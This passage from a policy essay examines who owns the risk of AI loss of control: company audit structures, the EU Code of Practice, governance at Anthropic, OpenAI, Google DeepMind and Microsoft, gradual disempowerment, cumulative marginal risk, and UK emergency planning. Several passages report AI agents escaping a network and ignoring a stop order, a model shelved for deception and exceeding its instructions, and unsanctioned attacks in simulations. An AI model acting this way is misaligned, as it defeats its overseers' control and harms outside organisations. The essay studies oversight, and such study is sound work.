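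Adding checks does not always make ownership clearer. A UK parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility. People in the first line may take more risks if they expect the second line to catch their mistakes.

### What internal auditors could examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could build the third line. An audit of a model checks whether its dangerous abilities and safeguards match what the developer's tests suggest. This gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, or the company's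 governance, including who can escalate or override a decision. These audits cost less and stay valid for longer.

The cheaper audits look like the better place to start for loss of control. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning in these tests, an internal service had failed on security, and it was unclear who had the right to pause a run. An auditor could have found these problems without understanding how the models worked.

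Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer audited once a year would release about three between audits. They discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits as alternatives. Auditors would also need logs and code to do the job well, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. They favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need.

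Schuett made the general case for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He thought they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, but warned that senior managers might capture them. That is a serious worry in a company still run by its founders. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Most outside checks covered particular model abilities or ordinary computer security.

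### The roles in the EU's Code of Practice

ISO/IEC 42001 lets "designated" managers accept the remaining risk but doesn't specify who they should be. The EU's more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to divide four responsibilities among the levels of the company. The Code presumes they have done so properly if they follow the arrangement below, as appropriate to their risks. The last column applies this arrangement to case A, in which agents break out of the developer's network and ignore an order to stop.

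| Responsibility | Who has it | What they would do in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them | Decide whether the run starts, stop it, and lead the response |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Assess the risk beforehand and challenge the decision to go ahead |
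| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council | Ask why the agents escaped, and change the people or the process |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Check in advance that the company can really cut off the agents |

The Code also requires the board to make sure these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

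The Code leaves ownership of a risk with the person who controls the work and gives a different executive the job of challenging them. The head of research therefore owns the danger that research creates. This is probably better than making a safety executive the owner. That executive would have to ask the head of research to stop a run, and so would be responsible for the risk without controlling it, like whoever wrote the impact assessment for the appointments agent. But the Code's arrangement works only if the challenger can take a disagreement to the board.

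The Code contributes most to the first two conditions, naming an owner and informing them. It does not expressly require that the owner be able to stop a run, though a head of research normally can. If the owner fails, the Commission can fine the company but not the executive.

### Four developers compared

The table scores four developers on their public documents and on what they did in 2026. "On paper" means the developer has promised something in a policy, but no public event has tested it. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the table lists the decision-makers given in their 2025 frameworks.

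| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Councils such as the AGI Safety Council | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Alphabet's management and board | Chief executive and board |
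| Recent change | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside reviews, April 2026 | Outside assessors start work inside the company, November 2026 | Lower thresholds added, April 2026 | New team to build its own advanced models, November 2025 |
| Named | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Informed | Partly | Partly | On paper | On paper |
| Able to stop work | Yes | Yes | Partly | On paper |
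| Answers to someone who can impose a cost | Partly | Partly | Weakly | Weakly |

Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took in 2024, so staff had a particular person to go to. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The company handles information less well. In August its staff noticed a record, held since January, of one unauthorised intrusion by its models.

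At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and accepts any remaining risk. This makes it clear enough who owns the risk of a release, but the group is weak because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it.

Ownership is less clear once a run is under way. Under the August 2026 rules, the most serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, and "those teams are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot rule out a real problem in time. Three teams are more likely to notice an alert than one, but they may disagree about whether to stop, or each may wait for another to act. In September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses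 six new safety incidents*).

Legal responsibility is spread even more widely. OpenAI makes a US company in its group responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish subsidiary responsible for following the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. It is doubtful whether they could stop a training run in the United States, and regulators should find out whether they can.

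OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors provide assurance, as auditors do, so they can improve what the risk's owner knows, but the owner still makes the decision.

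Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for dangerous models went to councils for approval. The framework named these councils, including the AGI Safety Council that co-founder Shane Legg led in 2025, only as examples, so it was unclear who would decide in a given case. It gets a "partly" for stopping work because it did not require any safeguards before further development. Microsoft made a stronger commitment, promising to pause development and deployment if it could not reduce a risk enough, but nobody outside the company can tell how that would work under pressure.

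All four companies do worst on the last condition. Their decision-makers answer mainly to boards, and a board's formal power may not be enough to hold them accountable. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

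### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

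The capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* do not measure tendencies like these. The company stopped the release even though no threshold required it to.

OpenAI clearly met two of the conditions. The test results reached the decision-maker before the launch, and the decision-maker was able to stop it. It is less clear who the decision-maker was. Jain explained the decision, but *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes it only to OpenAI. Under the framework, the final decision on a release belongs to the chief executive or a delegate.

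The decision hurt OpenAI. The model was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and the news came a day before DevDay, the company's event for software developers. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the model, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a company with strong reasons to release its best model will not always hold back, and competitors may take advantage when it does. This argument is persuasive about the last condition, the incentive to own the risk well. OpenAI lost customers by stopping, and no US official could have blocked the release if it had gone ahead. Its incentive came mostly from its own staff and its reputation.

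Doing no worse than its predecessor would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra safe. The UK AI Security Institute had just reported that the predecessor, the released GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Yet in one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. An owner who relies on a single test can get a badly incomplete picture.

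### Whom directors answer to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are incorporated in Delaware, and Microsoft in Washington State. Under Delaware law, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. They must obey laws that protect the public, but people outside the company cannot sue them for neglecting the public's interests.

The duty of loyalty does cover safety to some extent, because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the dangers most central to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two fatal plane crashes for $237.5 million. An AI developer's directors could face the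 same claim if they had no system for hearing about escaped agents.

But stockholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so the directors answer for harm to the company, and any money goes to it. Boeing received the $237.5 million, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims against Boeing.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public interest. The law protects their decision if it is informed, free of personal interest and not one that every sensible person would reject. They could therefore cancel a profitable model to protect the public and win in court. But the requirement to balance these interests does not create a legal duty to members of the public.

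Listing on a stock exchange makes the balance easier to enforce. To sue over it, stockholders in an unlisted company must together own 2% of the shares, which would be worth $20 billion in a company valued at $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. A charity worried about loss of control could buy that much and sue, though it would still have to overcome the lenient standard for directors.

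OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. This arrangement comes closer to a duty to the public than Anthropic's legal form, because elected officials were parties to it and can object if OpenAI breaks it.

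### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to give people other than investors a say in how Anthropic is run. Before the company's planned stock market listing, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). But one of those four seats was vacant in October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. If they split evenly, the deciding vote went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the board was meant to oversee.

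The October filing changes the balance of control again. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public. The Trust still elects most directors. On general stockholder matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so they can win an ordinary vote even if every other stockholder objects.

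Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. If enough founders leave, the Trust takes over. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its new powers over outside reviews count somewhat against that view, but they concern information and do not let the Trust stop a model.

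Neither the Trust nor the special share creates a duty that the public can enforce. Trustees must pursue the Trust's purpose, which matches Anthropic's own, but the agreement that governs them is not public, and the trustees choose their successors. The founders can generally vote as they like. The arrangement protects people who may want to put safety first from investors who do not. It offers much less protection if the founders misjudge the danger or decide that winning the race is the safest thing Anthropic can do.

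### Should the owner be inside the company?

The best reasons for an internal owner are that the people who train a model see its behaviour first and only they can cut off its computers. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days. A manager with the right alert could have learned of the attack, understood it and ordered a halt in that time, which no court or regulator could have done.

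The main objection is that the owner usually gains from taking the risk. A head of research wants results, and many employees own stock that rises in value when a new model succeeds. The people who could be harmed have no comparable influence over pay or promotion.

A company can also easily revoke an internal risk owner's mandate. OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Two senior executives took over his responsibilities, but one later left the company and the other moved to lead recruiting. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). There may have been good reasons for each move, but OpenAI needed no outside approval for any of them.

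British banking shows how someone inside a company can own a risk while an outside regulator imposes the penalty. After the parliamentary commission's criticism of the three lines, the UK required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve each manager. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. The EU, California and New York direct their AI fines at companies. A fine of £81,620 would hardly worry a senior executive at a leading AI developer, but a ban from the industry might. A written statement would at least settle in advance whose job it was to stop the run.

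## Loss of control that no single company causes

In case B, many firms can no longer take back decisions about loans, freight or hospital staffing from AI systems. No single person or company could stop this, whereas OpenAI had the power to halt its hacking tests. Each firm's risk documents could be accurate without covering this shared risk, so its owner would have to be someone who can see and influence many firms at once.

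### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a process like this could end in catastrophe even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable. Their argument has six claims, roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
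2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all of them depend on human work.
3. If AI replaces human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the economy or the state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. For example, companies that grow rich through automation can lobby against limits on it.
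6. If all three drift far enough from human interests, people could lose the ability to influence anything important, or even to meet their basic needs.

People have some influence simply because others need their work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, even if its leaders care nothing for them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would stop reaching workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

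Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push firms into this. AI systems are cheap to copy and work without rest, and employers pay no social security contributions for them. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. This would make case B especially hard to reverse. If a hospital stopped training staffing planners in 2028, it could not hire experienced ones in 2035.

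People might not notice the change, because it could happen during an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

### Objections

History gives some reason to doubt the argument. The share of income going to workers stayed near 60% through a century of automation, because people moved into work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could compete at nearly all mental work. A calculator, for example, still needs someone who knows what to calculate. We cannot tell from past automation whether people will keep an advantage in enough kinds of work.

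It is also doubtful that people lose political influence when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners do not work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. No country has yet reached the point where the state needs almost nobody's work, so what would happen then is unknown.

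Warnings from AI advisers loyal to their users would help people understand the trend, but would not remove the pressure to compete. An honest adviser might tell a bank manager that automated lending is bad for society, but that the bank will fail without it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. Still, good advice could help voters agree on rules that bind every competitor, as countries have done with child labour and pollution.

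*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could cause a recession or a political revolt, and either might cut off the investment that AI development needs. This makes a steady loss of power less likely, although a society that escaped it through economic collapse would not have managed the risk well.

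The claim that people could end up unable to meet their basic needs is by far the most speculative. Case B requires only strong competition and a loss of skills in a few important industries, which is much easier to believe.

Developers would be poorly placed to take responsibility for gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a product of many interacting systems rather than one agent. The paper concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream of developers, through attention to how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

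### How small risks add up

Developers can also together create a danger that none of them records, even when each assesses its own models carefully. This can happen when they judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline.

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 0.1% a year, and each developer may release a model if it raises the chance by no more than 20% above the level existing models create. Ten releases in a row that each add the full 20% would raise the chance to about 0.6% a year.

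| Release | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 20% | 73% |
| 7 | 0.36% | 20% | 258% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 20% | 519% |

If the public would tolerate a chance of 0.3%, the seventh release exceeds that limit, but its assessment shows the same 20% increase as the first. The tenth release adds about 0.1 percentage points, as much as the entire original risk, and still passes. By then the risk has grown sixfold, even though all ten assessments were correct.

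Alaga and Chen (2025) examine this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Ziosi and colleagues credit them with describing a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each increase in risk looks small and nobody reacts to the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, as it does in the table.

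Standards can also slip suddenly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that one careless company could prompt many others to lower their safeguards at the same time. Some kinds of accident become more common as more people use poorly protected models, though those companies might believe they are adding no risk because the danger already exists.

One reasonable defence of marginal risk is that a developer should not have to answer for hackers who would have attacked anyway. GovAI also notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but distinguishes these from new dangers such as rogue AI. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths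 from sharks. Absolute figures make risks easier to compare but do not stop them from accumulating. If each of the ten releases could add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of disaster would reach 1.1%.

The defence is weakest for loss of control. People could not lose control of advanced AI systems before those systems existed, so such scenarios have no baseline of the usual kind, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. Measured against a world without AI, the marginal risk of all the models together is their total risk.

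The total risk from several AI developers is hard to divide fairly among them. A discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses an extreme example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Together, these contributions come to 9.6 points, leaving almost 90 points that no developer would count as its own.

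A fixed baseline would show the growth in risk without making anybody responsible for it. One solution is to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the developers, as governments do with fishing quotas. This requires a body with authority over all the developers.

### What a bank supervisor can do

Banking has a similar problem. A bank that sells assets in a falling market makes itself safer, but if every bank does so, prices fall further and they are all in more danger. After the financial crisis of 2008, many countries gave somebody the job of watching the whole system, as well as each bank. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches the whole system.

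The committee looks at how fast lending is growing compared with the economy, how much banks owe one another, and how well they would all survive the same severe recession. It can make banks build up extra capital in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. When the pandemic began in March 2020, it cut one such requirement from 1% of banks' risk-weighted assets to zero so that banks could keep lending.

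Its rule on large mortgages is closer to a limit on total AI risk. Since 2014 the committee has wanted no more than 15% of new mortgages to be at least 4.5 times the borrower's income. Regulators first applied this limit to each large lender. In 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed it, as long as the total across all lenders stayed at about 15%. A supervisor for AI could in principle limit the total risk from new models in the same way.

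A supervisor would first need something to measure. Bank loans and capital can be measured in money, but there is no agreed measure of how far a country depends on AI, or of how likely its models are to escape control. A supervisor could track the share of income that goes to workers, or how many firms could operate for a week without AI. These figures would be useful but rough, and they might look alarming only after the dependence had become hard to reverse. A bank can rebuild its capital in a few years, but replacing a generation of experienced staff could take decades.

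The supervisor's limited reach is another difficulty. A bank needs permission to operate in the UK, which gives British regulators power over it. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, and the firms in case B work in industries with separate regulators or hardly any regulation.

Financial regulators could still take responsibility for part of case B. UK rules require banks to show that they can keep important services running through severe disruption. The Treasury can also designate outside suppliers as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators set rules for them. A regulator could use these powers to ask whether a bank could still make loans if its AI supplier failed. But the bank might answer that it would switch to another AI supplier. Switching would protect its customers from an outage, but no person would be able to take over the decisions.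 Nobody has comparable powers over freight companies' use of AI.

### The UK's national risk registers

Governments keep risk registers too. The UK publishes a National Risk Register, which is the public version of a classified assessment. Smyth (2025), in *Department of Health and Social Care*, told Parliament that each risk in the register has a designated owner in the department that leads on it. It matters whether loss of control has an entry, because an entry would give the risk an owner.

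The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July, a day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and before anyone had announced it. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 95 risks. The new ones include failures of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on water supplies. The guide mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier, but does not list loss of control among the new risks.

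The guide classifies the impact of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that erodes the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, are sudden events that need an emergency response. Case B would fit well under chronic risks, but case A, where agents escape and break into another organisation's computers, is clearly acute. Case A would also be awkward to assess, because the register estimates the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other events over five, and an escaped agent can behave like an attacker without any person having meant harm.

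Low probability alone would not justify leaving loss of control out of the register, which includes a national power failure that the guide describes as unlikely but catastrophic. However, planners use the worst plausible version of each risk and exclude "highly unlikely extremes", so an entry on loss of control would probably describe something much milder than the end of human control.

The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which includes 26 of them. Its chapter on AI discusses bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, but does not name loss of control or a department in charge. It comes close to the argument about gradual disempowerment only where it warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue. It treats this as a problem for public finances and does not discuss whether a government that needs fewer taxpayers might also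 listen to them less.

In February, Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the internal AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) covers loss-of-control scenarios. British officials have therefore not overlooked the danger. The register also makes DSIT the obvious candidate to own the risk, though keeping a register does not give a department the authority to stop an AI system.

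The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns 46 types of emergency to departments, and none is about AI. For disrupted services, the lead department usually depends on which service has failed. If escaped AI agents disabled hospitals in England, the health department would lead, and if they disabled banks, the Treasury would. If it were unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office would advise the prime minister and coordinate the response in the meantime.

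This arrangement could work reasonably well for case A once the damage had started, but it is poorly suited to case B. The Treasury might understand automated lending, the transport department, freight, and the health department, hospital staffing. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone asking whether the country could still function if the AI systems had to be removed. The Cabinet Office is best placed to ask this, since it oversees the whole system for handling emergencies.

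The government leaves some risks out of the 2023 document for national security reasons, so loss of control may have a lead department that the public does not know about. That would help officials prepare, but it would be less useful to an engineer at an AI company who needed to know whom to call.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The resulting study, which RAND published in 2024, covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and three natural or environmental dangers. The law made the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency responsible for coordinating the assessment, but it did not give either agency the power to halt an AI training run.

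### Who can study the danger and who can act

Governments have put more effort into understanding loss of control than into deciding who would stop it. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. The institute tests advanced models and researches ways to keep them under control. The House of Lords Library describes a separate Central AI Risk Function in DSIT that works with the institute to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks.

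The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The department renamed the centre in 2025 and asked it to develop voluntary standards and to test models for dangers to national security, under voluntary agreements with developers.

| Body | Its part in managing loss of control | Can it make a developer stop? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and researches safeguards | No |
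| Central AI Risk Function, UK | Coordinates work on AI risks | No |
| Cabinet Office, UK | Coordinates preparation for national emergencies and the response to them | Not by itself |
| CAISI, US | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | No |
| UK ministers | Can make temporary emergency regulations | Possibly, in a serious emergency in the UK |
| European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | It can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |

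A body that only studies the danger can still be valuable. A developer may delay a model because of the AI Security Institute's findings, and officials need to understand the technology to use emergency powers sensibly. But an owner needs authority as well as information, so the institute is closer to an auditor than to an owner.

### Plans for an emergency

In February 2026, an MP asked how the UK government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* by describing the AI Security Institute's research and a programme distributing up to £27 million for alignment work. He did not mention an emergency plan or say who would be in charge.

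Labour MP Sobel told Parliament in June that the UK had no power to shut down a dangerous data centre (Sobel, 2026, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*). He proposed creating that power through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reports that, under his plan, data centres would install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and operators could challenge an order in the High Court.

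Sobel may have slightly overstated the gap. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that confiscate property or ban particular activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. They could probably use these regulations to close a data centre. However, the regulations last no more than 30 days, and the Act does not require data centres to install a switch or practise using it. The government has begun gathering views for a review of the Act, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

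The government rejected the proposed kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is right about a model that runs on computers abroad, but it is a weak reason not to prepare for one that runs in a British data centre, where cutting the power could stop an attack on a hospital even if other copies survived.

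A month later the government partly accepted the need for a plan. Narayan announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the country could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to the same bill to help it learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause could be hard to enforce against a developer with no offices in Britain.

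Other proposals are more specific about what should happen during an incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. In a study commissioned by the UK government, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on how to recognise loss of control, and that developers decide in advance how to escalate and contain an incident. The House of Lords Library lists a more ambitious proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, for countries to set up matching off switches so they could quickly shut down escaped systems.

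These plans are mostly for events like case A. In case B, an off switch would be nearly useless, because it would shut down the systems that approve loans and staff hospitals when nobody was left to do that work. Ministers would probably refuse to use it, however worried they were. A useful plan would need to start years earlier, for example by making essential services keep enough trained people to run without AI and regularly test that they can. That would cost money every year, and any firm that did it alone would be at a disadvantage. Parliament could impose the same cost on all of them, but it has not given anyone the job of working out which services need this protection.
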